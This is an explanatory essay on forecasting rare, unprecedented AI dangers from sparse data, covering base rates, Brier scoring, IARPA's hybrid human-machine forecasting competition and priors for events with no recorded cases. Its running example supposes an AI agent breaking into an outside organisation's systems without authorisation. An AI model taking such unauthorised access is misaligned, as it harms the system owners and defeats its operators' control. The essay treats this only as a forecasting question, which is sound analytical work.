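# Forecasting new kinds of dangerous AI events when there is little past data

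## Forecasting events that have not happened before

Probabilistic forecasting means stating the likelihood of a future event as a number and later checking that number against what happened. Intelligence agencies use it for wars and elections, and weather services use it for storms. Governments and AI developers want the same kind of number for dangers from artificial intelligence, such as the chance that an AI system will break into someone else's computers or give an untrained person real help with a pathogen. Forecasters usually start by counting how often similar events have happened before, but these dangers have few or no precedents to count.

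### Questions and base rates

A forecasting question consists of an event, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event took place. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical one: what will the price of gasoline be in the Nairobi market in November 2019? The rule specified a public food-security database, the fields to read, and the hours of the week when the organisers would check it.

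The rule matters more for AI. Suppose someone had asked on 1 January 2026 whether an AI agent would break into an outside organisation's systems without authorisation during 2026. (An agent here is a language model that operates software tools over many steps with little supervision.) This question was written later, and nobody put it to forecasters at the time. The answer is yes if an agent gains access that neither the owner of the systems nor the people running the agent had authorised, and one of them confirms it publicly. A looser rule that also counted criminals using an agent to break in would make a different question, with a longer past record. This section leaves the outcome aside for now, because readers who know it will judge any earlier probability by whether it turned out right.

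Forecasters normally begin with a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and take from it a base rate, meaning how often the event happened in that set. They then adjust for the particulars of the present case. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, noticed a useful reference class among their 1,499 questions on current affairs. These questions ask whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months. The answer is almost always no, so the base rate is lower than someone who had read only the announcement would guess.

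The instructions for the forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) include a standard formula for turning a count into a probability. If the event happened *k* times in *n* years and *t* years remain, the chance of at least one more is 1 − exp(−*kt*/*n*), assuming such events arrive independently and at a steady rate. Three cases in ten years give a 26% chance of at least one more in the coming year.

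Forecasters can estimate a rate for a rare event if it has happened before. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey cites an estimate that a magnetic storm like the one that brought down Quebec's power grid in 1989 will recur about every 44 years, or with a probability of 2.2% a year. The bigger storms of 1859 and 1921 look like 500-year events but came 62 years apart, so a rate estimated from so few storms is uncertain.

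When *k* = 0, the formula gives a probability of 0, however distant the deadline. This is the result for the break-in question if the reference class is unauthorised break-ins by AI agents and the forecaster knows of none. If the class is break-ins by anybody, the formula gives almost 100%. Neither figure helps a security team, and counting past events cannot settle which class is right.

### Three kinds of forecaster

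A time-series model is a statistical model that projects a regularly measured quantity from its own past values, such as next month's fuel price from the prices of the last ten years. These models take little effort to run and give consistent results, but they need a series of past measurements, and nobody keeps a monthly index of break-ins by AI agents.

A language-model forecaster is a system built on a large language model that searches for information and outputs a probability. Developers tend to tell it to start from a base rate, as a person would. The instructions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) have the model form a base rate from a reference class, then search, revise after each result, and submit a number between 0.05 and 0.95. The lower limit prevents the system from answering 1% or 3%, even when it has good grounds to. The design in *From Narrative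 to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) also starts from a base probability, then multiplies the odds by a factor for each further consideration. Where no quantitative model applies, the instructions call for "the best available qualitative assessment". For an unprecedented event, the starting probability is therefore the language model's own judgement, and any error in it carries through the later calculations.

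People are the third kind. They may forecast alone, but more often an organiser combines many people's answers. Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Elicitation is any set procedure for getting numerical judgements from people or models. One such procedure is the Delphi process, which runs in rounds. Between rounds, participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own.

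A hybrid forecasting system combines human forecasts with forecasts from machine models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set out to test this approach in its *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. The paper *SAGE* describes one of the competing systems, in which software translated some questions into a standard code for political events and showed the human forecasters how often events with similar codes had occurred. This helps only if the code list has an entry for the kind of event in question.

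The case for combining human and machine forecasts is that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Benjamin and colleagues argue that machine methods typically do well when there is enough past data, but badly on rare or idiosyncratic events. People, they say, can draw on knowledge that no dataset holds, but a few analysts cannot keep up with hundreds of questions. They based their design on these assumptions, but that does not show how far the assumptions held.

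### Two forms of the cold-start problem

Writers on forecasting use the term "cold-start problem" for two separate difficulties. One is forecasting events when there are no past cases to learn from. The other is deciding how much weight to give each forecaster when there are no past scores to go by.

One is that the event has no past cases. Retailers face this with new products, and DataRobot's *Cold start demand forecasting*, a software vendor's guide, uses "cold start" for predicting sales of a product that has no sales history. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, describes the same gap in an essay for the *Metaculus Journal*. He counts wars, famines and pandemics as routine because they have happened often enough for forecasters to estimate their frequency. For a first-of-its-kind event, he offers two fallbacks, projecting a chain of events forward or comparing the event with similar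 but more ordinary ones. The number of possible chains grows quickly, and comparisons become less useful as the events become less alike. He recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which excellent physicists with a detailed model calculated the yield of a new kind of bomb on the assumption that only one isotope of lithium would contribute to the explosion. A second isotope also reacted, and this one error made their estimate too low by a factor of 2.5.

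The other form is a lack of past scores. An organiser who wants to give more weight to the better forecasters has to know who they are, but nobody has a record at the start of a tournament. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) use the term in this sense in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. Benjamin and colleagues had the same problem with machines, because with each new type of question it was again uncertain whether the models or the people would do better.

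Questions about AI danger usually lack both past cases to count and scores showing how well the forecasters do on such questions. A tournament can lack scores on its first day even if every question concerns the oil price, for which decades of data exist, but scores accumulate as questions close. The lack of past cases is harder to fix, because even a panel of forecasters with long and excellent records has no break-ins by AI agents to count. The panel may have scores from elections and wars, but only scores on the new questions could show whether that skill carries over to a new technology.

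### Capabilities, incidents and large-scale harm

How much history is missing depends on what exactly the question is about, and discussions of AI risk often slide between three targets.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, shown in a test, that could enable serious harm. One example is an agent's ability to break into a practice network. Another is uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers can measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without the system. Of the three, capabilities have the most past data. Developers and outside testers evaluate one model after another, so forecasters can plot the scores and project them forward, although the record is short, the tests keep changing, and the first time a model crosses a given threshold has no precedent.

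An incident is an event outside a test's intended limits in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The break-in question concerns an incident, and at the start of 2026 the record of incidents was sparse and depended on somebody noticing and reporting them. Bosse and colleagues had a similar but more general problem when they checked answers automatically. Some of the hardest questions to check required proof that something had *not* happened when the event would not have made the news. If the victim never detects a break-in, the question is answered no even though the break-in happened.

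There are no past cases of AI causing large-scale harm, such as an attack on infrastructure that kills many people. Forecasters have to draw on cases from wars, pandemics and industrial disasters, or reason without cases. Deliberate attacks are even harder to forecast. In the National Academies proceedings, Nestor Alfonzo Santamaria of the OECD remarks that countries have complex mathematical models for natural hazards but none for many malicious threats.

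A model may have a dangerous capability for years without causing an incident, because nobody gives it the opportunity or because safeguards hold, and most incidents will be far less severe than a catastrophe. Correctly forecasting the result of a capability test therefore doesn't show that someone can forecast the harm.

### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds write it as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Some studies, including one by Benjamin and colleagues, add up the squared distances for every possible answer,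 which gives a score between 0 and 2. On a yes/no question this score is exactly double, so the 5% forecast scores 1.805 if the event happens.

Calibration is a narrower idea, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Bosse and colleagues found that their language models were somewhat miscalibrated. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while about 29% of the questions came out yes.

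The Brier score rewards honesty. As *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains, its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If the true chance is *p*, a forecast of *f* scores on average (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is the same for everybody, so only the squared error in the probability separates one forecaster from another. For small probabilities that error is tiny. Suppose the true chance is 3%:

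| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0300 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0295 |
| 3% | 0.9409 | 0.0009 | 0.0291 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0295 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

If the true probability of an event is 3%, a forecaster who says 1% worsens their Brier score by only 0.0004 on average, and one who says 0% worsens it by 0.0009. For comparison, Kučinskas and colleagues reported a gap of 0.017, about forty times the first figure, between superforecasters and the best language models of the time on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting.

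Luck easily hides differences of that size. In 97 of every 100 questions, the event does not happen and the 1% forecaster scores better by 0.0008. In the other three, it happens and the 3% forecaster scores better by 0.0392. The gap therefore varies between questions with a standard deviation of roughly 0.0068, and its average reaches two standard errors only after about 1,200 independent questions. By the same calculation, telling a correct 70% forecast from a mistaken 60% one takes about 340. Benjamin and colleagues had 398 questions of all kinds in an eight-month tournament. Questions about AI danger are also far from independent, since one strong new model can change the answer to a dozen of them.

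*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) mentions logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalises anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened. In the example above, this harsher rule reduces the number of questions needed, but only to about 840. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened is misleading, because someone who always says 50% then beats someone who correctly said 3%, with a squared error of 0.25 against 0.94. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) argues that this practice can discredit even the most skilful forecasts available, and finds almost no remedy other than scoring all the cases.

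The tournaments that established how well good forecasters can perform mostly avoided such questions. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the organisers at IARPA chose events that question writers had judged between 10% and 90% likely, and Bosse and colleagues still list a "non-extreme base rate" and timely resolution among the main qualities of a good question. These choices make sense for measuring skill, but most of the dangers at issue here fall outside the range where that skill has been demonstrated. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events become rarer. When they wrote, nobody had tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

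Their paper answers criticism from the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who hold that such forecasting is the wrong tool for catastrophes. The critics' reply, *The Probability Conflation* (2023), mainly objects that the error in a probability can be small while the error in the quantity that matters, such as the number of deaths, is unbounded. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) adds the practical worry that people who hear a low number may behave as though there were no risk. The objection about size is strong against yes/no questions on large-scale harm but weaker against a question like the break-in, where a first occurrence is informative whatever the damage.

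Tetlock and colleagues reply that people who decline to estimate probabilities still do so implicitly. Nobody can prepare for every worst case, and whoever decides which ones deserve money is already ranking them by likelihood. They ask what a prudent American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if his estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether he would have been more likely to act if he had known his briefers' track records, though such records hardly exist for events this rare.

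## How hybrid human-machine systems met the cold-start problem

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition is the most fully documented case of forecasting systems that had to start without data. In trials in 2018 and 2019, hundreds of people and automatic models forecast the same events in politics, economics, health and science. The aim was to give US intelligence agencies more accurate and timely forecasts, according to IARPA's short official summary, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)*. The machine forecasts came from time-series models and other statistical tools, because the competition predated the use of language-model forecasters.

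The rules produced both forms of the cold-start problem, a lack of past cases and a lack of past scores. New questions appeared every week, and teams sometimes learned a question's data source only a couple of hours before forecasters saw the question. Teams could fix bugs, but they could not choose a model or adjust its settings by hand.

### From a question to a combined forecast

SAGE, the system that Benjamin and colleagues entered, first looked for a data series that matched the question. Beger and Ward (2018) built this step and describe it in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. The software compared the question's title with a list of known patterns, each linked to a dataset and a way of processing it. For the Nairobi gasoline question, it fetched past prices from the food-security database.

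A time-series model then projected the series forward. The standard choice was an ARIMA model, which predicts the next value from recent values and its own recent errors, often after converting the series into period-to-period changes. An automatic procedure chose how many past values and errors to use. The model produced a range of likely prices, and the software calculated how much of that range fell within each answer option.

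In 2019, Benjamin and colleagues randomly divided 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, into three groups. The first group saw news articles and a chart of past values. The second also saw a model's forecast. The third saw all of this and could also switch models, change the range of data and adjust the result. Everyone entered their own probabilities and could ignore the model's forecast. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on a separate platform with no charts or machine forecasts.

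Each day, the software combined the forecasts into one set of probabilities. It kept the most recent 40% of human forecasts on each question and gave less weight to the older ones among them. It gave more weight to people who had good past scores, revised often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources. It then added the machine forecast with its own weight.

### Questions without a data series

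The first step, matching a question to a data series, often failed. Beger and Ward analysed 156 questions from the 2018 trial, and 101 had no matching series. Another six had a series but no machine forecast, which left 49 with both. In 2019, 177 of 398 questions, or about 45%, had charts and ARIMA forecasts.

SAGE's developers tried other models on the remaining questions. They built some specifically for elections and the resignation of national leaders. Others used the answers to similar past questions or a database of political events. Benjamin and colleagues report that these models either covered very few questions or were inaccurate. For the question about a break-in by an AI agent, SAGE would have had no chart and, at best, a machine forecast of doubtful quality.

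A poor substitute for missing data could make forecasts worse. One question in 2018 asked how much oil Iraq would produce in May. The official figures were in PDF reports that the software could not easily read, so the team used another source, whose figures fell in the wrong answer option. Volunteers who saw both the faulty chart and the machine forecast had an average Brier score of 0.45, on the competition's scale from 0 (best) to 2. Those who saw neither averaged 0.11, and those who saw only the faulty chart did best, averaging 0.07, but each of these two averages rests on five forecasts.

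Benjamin and colleagues concluded that they should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. Marginal data tended to produce extreme forecasts, which were occasionally very good but more often very bad. Anyone who substitutes a convenient series, such as ordinary data breaches, for missing records of AI incidents runs the same risk.

### Choosing models and weights without past scores

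SAGE's developers started simply, using the automatic ARIMA procedure for every time-series forecast. As questions closed, the team could compare 28 candidates, and it switched to an average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight. This average clearly beat a neural network. A complex model has more settings to estimate, and accuracy varied so much between questions that a few dozen results were not enough to identify the right settings.

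The researchers also had to decide how much weight to give a machine forecast relative to the human ones. They chose starting weights by backcasting, which means testing a rule on past questions with known answers. Their first rule gave the machine a fixed share of the crowd's weight, for example a quarter. The best version in 2019 instead counted the machine as a fixed number of average forecasters, eight on time-series questions and four on other questions, where the models were less sophisticated.

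Suppose the machine forecast is 2% and every person says 12%. If three people of average skill have answered and the machine forecast has the weight of four such people, the combined forecast is (4 × 2% + 3 × 12%) / 7 = 6.3%. With twenty people it is 10.3%.

| People who have answered | Machine counts as four | Machine counts as eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
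| 100 | 11.6% | 11.3% |

Under the earlier rule, which gave the machine a quarter of the crowd's weight, the combined forecast would be 10% however many people had answered. The newer rule makes more sense for ordinary questions, because the average of three people's forecasts is unreliable and a model can steady it. It is riskier on an unfamiliar question. If the machine's forecast is 2% only because its data contain no past cases, it adds no information but still cuts a three-person estimate almost in half. The weight of four came from experience with other subjects, so it could not reflect how good the model was on the new one.

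The developers also adjusted how far the software sharpened the crowd's forecast. An average of many people's probabilities tends to be too cautious, partly because each person knows only some of what the group knows. Forecasting systems therefore often sharpen the average by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, commonly by raising the odds to a power. With a power of 1.2, a crowd forecast of 12% becomes 8.4%, and with a power of 0.8 it becomes 16.9%. These powers are illustrations, not SAGE's settings. The right amount of sharpening depends on how much the crowd knows, which becomes clear only as questions close. SAGE's best version moved forecasts towards the middle at the start of the season and sharpened them slightly by the end. Looking back, Benjamin and colleagues identified this milder sharpening as the main feature that distinguished their best method for combining human forecasts.

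The last remedy was to direct people to neglected questions. A recommender gave each person a list based on which questions they had answered before and how well they had done on similar ones. It moved unpopular questions up the list and hid those that already had plenty of forecasts. The recommender also had a cold-start problem, because its users took about two months to do consistently better than people who saw a standard list. After that, their Brier scores were about 7% lower. In a simulation, the team regularly dropped the worst forecasters and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. This improved the score from 0.397 to 0.375 with only 38% of the forecasts, but it too relied on closed questions to identify the worst forecasters.

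### Results of the 2019 trial

SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best method that used only the control group. The comparison was uneven because the SAGE method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people.

Benjamin and colleagues later analyzed the sources of the 0.0333 gap. Applying SAGE's method of combining human forecasts to the control group would have closed 31% of the gap. Adding SAGE's own forecasters raised the share to 97%. Adding machine forecasts at the combining stage supplied the remaining 3%, or about 0.001 points. The machines' full contribution may have been larger, because many of SAGE's forecasters had seen model output before they answered. In a separate analysis of questions with the strongest model, crowds that could see machine forecasts scored 6% better than crowds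 that could not, and adding machine forecasts at the end improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these single-stage effects was statistically significant.

Seeing a machine forecast helped skilled people but not average ones. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question, so that 0 was average and lower was better. The group with machine forecasts scored −0.537 at the 25th percentile, which marks off the best quarter of scores, and the control group scored −0.486. On average, though, the control group did better than all three SAGE groups. Participants who could adjust the model rarely did.

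The models and the crowd did well on different questions. On 153 questions that allowed a direct comparison, the two main models beat the average person but did slightly worse than the best combination of forecasts from people who had not seen machine forecasts. The correlation between the scores of the better model and this crowd was only 0.3, so combining their forecasts could correct some of the mistakes in each. But the team found no feature of the questions that reliably predicted which to trust. This second form of the cold-start problem had only begun to ease after eight months and hundreds of questions. Near the end of the season, a statistical classifier given one machine forecast that would beat the crowd and one that would not ranked them correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

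A more complex method also depended on past scores. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020) describes a neural network that SAGE's developers trained to combine the forecasts. When the forecasts carried no forecaster identifiers, the network scored 0.303 with or without machine forecasts added to the human ones. Adding machine forecasts helped only when each forecast had an identifier, which let the network learn which forecasters were reliable.

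Machine forecasts helped most clearly when human forecasts were scarce. When Benjamin and colleagues randomly deleted some of the human forecasts, the combined forecast lost less accuracy if it included machine forecasts. This would help an organisation with hundreds of questions and a small panel, provided the models have data. The trial cannot show whether the benefit extends to a first-of-its-kind danger, because most of the questions concerned routine matters such as interest rates, oil prices, disease counts and elections, and the overall scores average across all of them.

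### People and machines in 2018

In the 2018 trial, volunteers had the best average Brier score, 0.32, followed by the machine with 0.39 and paid workers with 0.43. But the machine answered only questions with data. Paid workers scored 0.38 to 0.39 on those questions, so the machine was about level with them and well behind the volunteers.

People did only slightly worse when no data series existed. Beger and Ward divided the volunteers into three groups by what the platform could show them. The groups scored between 0.23 and 0.32 on questions with data and a machine forecast, and between 0.26 and 0.38 on questions without data (higher scores are worse). The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but the result fits the idea that human judgement depends less on a long record.

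Their breakdown by data source includes a few subjects on which the machine beat both groups of people:

| Subject | Questions | Machine | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.321 | 0.517 |
| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.355 | 0.504 | 0.648 |
| Armed conflict and protest, several answer options | 4 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.790 |
| Armed conflict and protest, two answer options | 7 | 0.611 | 0.533 | 0.396 |
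| Food prices | 3 | 0.386 | 0.220 | 0.121 |

The hacking result is closest to the break-in question, but it rests on two questions and could be luck. Beger and Ward suggest that the machine had an advantage because the data came as long lists of separate incidents, which software could turn into monthly counts, while many users lacked the technical skill to do this. The machine therefore did well because somebody had recorded hacking incidents for years. A similar list of break-ins by AI agents might in time make simple models useful for forecasting the number of break-ins, but it could not help forecast the first.

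People also failed to recognise good machine forecasts. On the ten questions where the machine did best, its error was 55% below the average of all the groups, yet volunteers who saw its forecasts did 24% worse than that average. Across the whole trial, seeing a machine forecast slightly reduced accuracy. Paid workers joined partway through and only in some groups, so the trial cannot provide a reliable estimate of the effect of seeing machine forecasts.

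### Hybrids with language models

A language model can give a probability for any question, even one without a data series, so it fills the gap in coverage that limited SAGE. It is still unclear how much weight that probability deserves.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language-model assistant. Some had an assistant designed to give good forecasting advice, and others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Since even the overconfident assistant helped, the benefit may have come from something other than the quality of its probabilities, such as prompting people to think longer. Six questions are also too few to show how such assistants affect forecasts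 of rare events.

Combining finished forecasts has had mixed results. The language-model system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than the consensus of heavily traded prediction markets, but combining the two beat either alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, combining the best human with the best model did worse than the model alone. On US influenza, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that the best mixture of a prediction market and a group of disease models, measured by Brier score, gave the market no weight. All three results fit the explanation in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, that combining helps when forecasters make different mistakes. A weaker forecaster with independent errors can therefore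 add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others' information.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure that needs no weights. One person and a machine each answer yes or no, and a second person decides if they disagree. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *m* the chance that the machine is right. If their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*. Replacing *m* with *h* gives the accuracy of a majority vote of three people, so the procedure beats the vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a person. If people are right 60% of the time and the machine 65%, the procedure is right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the vote. With people at 60%, the machine does better alone once its accuracy exceeds about 69%.

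Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to 52 yes/no questions from the 2019 trial, with SAGE's best time-series model as the machine. The procedure was right about 10.4 percentage points more often than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% fewer human answers. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the machine, its advantage in accuracy was about 4.5 points. On both of these datasets and the four others they tried, the machine alone was even more accurate. The reason to use the procedure is therefore that a person approves every decision and the process takes less human time than a majority vote.

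Berger and colleagues' method is poorly suited to rare dangers because it turns every human forecast below 50% into a no, so forecasts of 3% and 40% count as the same answer. On the break-in question, human forecasts of 12% and a machine forecast of 2% would both count as a no. Lowering the threshold at which the machine's forecast counts as a yes would bring in a second person more often, but the final answer would still be no unless at least one person thought the event more likely than not.

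Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, kept the probabilities and studied the weight directly. They start from an existing forecast *g*, which may come from a crowd, a market or a time-series model, and move it part of the way towards the language model's forecast *f*:

combined forecast = *g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

With the outcome *y* equal to 1 or 0, the value of λ that minimises the average Brier score is

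λ = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

where E means the average over questions. The weight is positive if the model tends to be lower when the existing forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. The denominator needs only the two forecasts, but the numerator needs outcomes. No amount of disagreement between people and a model can therefore show who deserves more weight until some questions have closed.

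Their method is cautious when outcomes are scarce, leaving the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions of any kind have closed. After that, it learns one set of weights from all questions and another for each source of forecasts, such as a particular market. With *n* closed questions from a source, that source's weights count for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the total, so ten closed questions give them a share of 17% and fifty give them half. SAGE instead gave the machine a substantial weight from the first day.

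Tiwari and colleagues tested four language models on 4,974 questions, scoring forecasts from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The best model alone scored 0.0946, much worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts at 0.0757. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved the score by 3.35%, to 0.0732. The models' total weight was about 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on those with the most. If the crowd forecasts 12% and all four models forecast 2%, the combined forecast before recalibration is 10.0% with the higher weight and 11.7% with the lower. Showing a model the existing forecast first roughly halved the value of its contribution, which is a reason to collect human and machine forecasts separately.

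The evidence for this method is still provisional. The models made their forecasts after the events, although the researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training data ended and gave the models no way to search for information. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size, but its 95% confidence interval included zero. The researchers' questions came from general prediction markets, forecasting crowds and regularly published data. The method groups questions by source, so a break-in question posted on one of those platforms would get weights learned from all the earlier questions there, whether or not any of them concerned a similar event.

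## Estimating a probability from few or no recorded cases

A surgeon may have done fifty operations without a death, and an airline may never have had a fatal crash, but neither record shows that the risk is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses how to estimate a probability when the event has not occurred in any recorded trial. The standard rules avoid an estimate of zero by combining the record with an assumption, which largely determines the estimate when the record is short.

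### Rules for an empty record

Laplace's rule of succession dates from the 18th century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next trial at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that before the first trial, every value of the unknown chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior. This prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not.

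Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of days on which it has risen. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts that John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule. The rule ignores everything people know about why an event happens, which is a serious fault for sunrises but a smaller one for events that nobody understands well.

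The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on chances close to 0% and 100%, because many events almost never happen or almost always do. The forecaster adds half an imaginary case of each kind, so the estimate becomes (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1).

The rule of three gives an upper limit on an event's probability, not a best estimate. After *n* trials without the event, the upper 95% limit on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*. If the probability per trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* and is lower still for any higher *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications, but only for more than 30 patients.

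Suppose a forecaster considers the break-in question on 1 January 2026 with three years of records and no disclosed case. Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%, for the coming year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/4, or 12.5%. The rule of three gives a useless upper limit of 100%. The exact limit, from solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, is 63%. Three years are too few to rule out high probabilities, since even a yearly chance of 50% would produce three years without a case one time in eight. Some break-ins may also have gone undetected or undisclosed.

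### What counts as a trial

Unlike an operation, which is a natural trial, a year is only a convenient unit, so the forecaster could equally count 36 clean months. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next month is clean is 37/38. If it is, the chance for the month after that is 38/39, and so on. The chance that all twelve months are clean is the product of these fractions, 37/49, so the chance of at least one break-in during the year is 24.5%.

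Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace this discrepancy to the prior. Before seeing any data, a forecaster who counts in years puts the chance of a break-in during the first year at 50%, while one who counts in months puts it at 12/13, or 92%. After three years without a break-in, the two estimates are much closer but still differ.

To remove the effect of the unit, Sevilla and Erdil make the trials shorter and shorter until time is continuous. After *T* years with *S* events, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years becomes

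1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1)

With no events in three years, this gives 25% for the next year. One disclosed case in those three years would raise the figure to 44%. If the forecaster starts the period at the first known case, that case should not count, because a period chosen this way always contains a case.

Simplifying the calculation can also change the estimate. A forecaster's profile at the RAND Forecasting Initiative includes a spreadsheet formula that treats each day as a trial and uses the same daily chance for the whole forecast period. The formula does not lower that chance after each further day without an event, so it gives 28% after three years without one.

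The starting date matters even more. The essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the rule counts only the years from a chosen start. If each year is one trial, starting in 2025 gives 33% for 2026, and starting in 2016 gives 8%. Few language-model agents could have attempted a break-in in 2016, so the early years that bring the estimate down to 8% are hardly evidence of low risk.

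Counting trials in calendar time also ignores how much people use agents. As an invented example, suppose agent use doubles every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 2, then 4, and then 8 in the year of the forecast. If the first 7 units were clean, Laplace's rule with units of use as trials gives a chance of (7 + 1)/(15 + 1), or 50%, that the next 8 are all clean.

| Method | Trial | Chance of a first break-in in the next year |
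|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | Year | 12.5% |
| Laplace's rule | Year | 20% |
| Laplace's rule | Month | 24.5% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's formula | Continuous time | 25% |
| Laplace's rule | Unit of use, doubling yearly | 50% |

All five estimates use the same record, which contains no events. Counting in months instead of years raises the estimate by less than five percentage points, but counting use instead of time raises it by at least 25. If use keeps doubling every year, the last estimate stays at 50% no matter how many years pass without an event, because each new year brings slightly more use than all the earlier years combined.

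Even with a good measure of use, the formulas assume that the chance of an event per unit of use stays the same. A new model may be better at breaking in than the models behind the clean record, or a developer may have added safeguards that make old failures less likely. The formulas don't account for either change, so forecasters have to judge how much of the old record still applies.

### Adding outside knowledge

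The uniform and Jeffreys priors both give a 50% chance that the event happens in more than half of all trials. Winkler and colleagues object that hardly anyone believes this about a rare event. They prefer an informative prior, one that includes what the forecaster already knows.

Winkler and colleagues give the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has had one. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start with a best estimate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate of the risk to the next patient is 0.022%, and the 95% limit is 0.11%.

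Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious estimate can backfire. An experimental screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns for rare disorders without a false alarm when the daughter of James Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors, became the first to test positive. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate is no more than 3 in 13,000. If that limit is used as the rate, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance is 5.3%. The higher false-alarm rate therefore made the illness look less likely. Similarly, a security team that overstates the false-alarm rate of a system for monitoring AI agents will take its first alarm less seriously than it should.

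The contrast agent had a predecessor with a known risk, but a new kind of AI danger has no obvious predecessor. The forecaster has to judge which older technologies or events resemble it.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted Laplace's rule to estimate when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an event with no past cases. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field of AI began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 researchers had worked for 64 years without building AGI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

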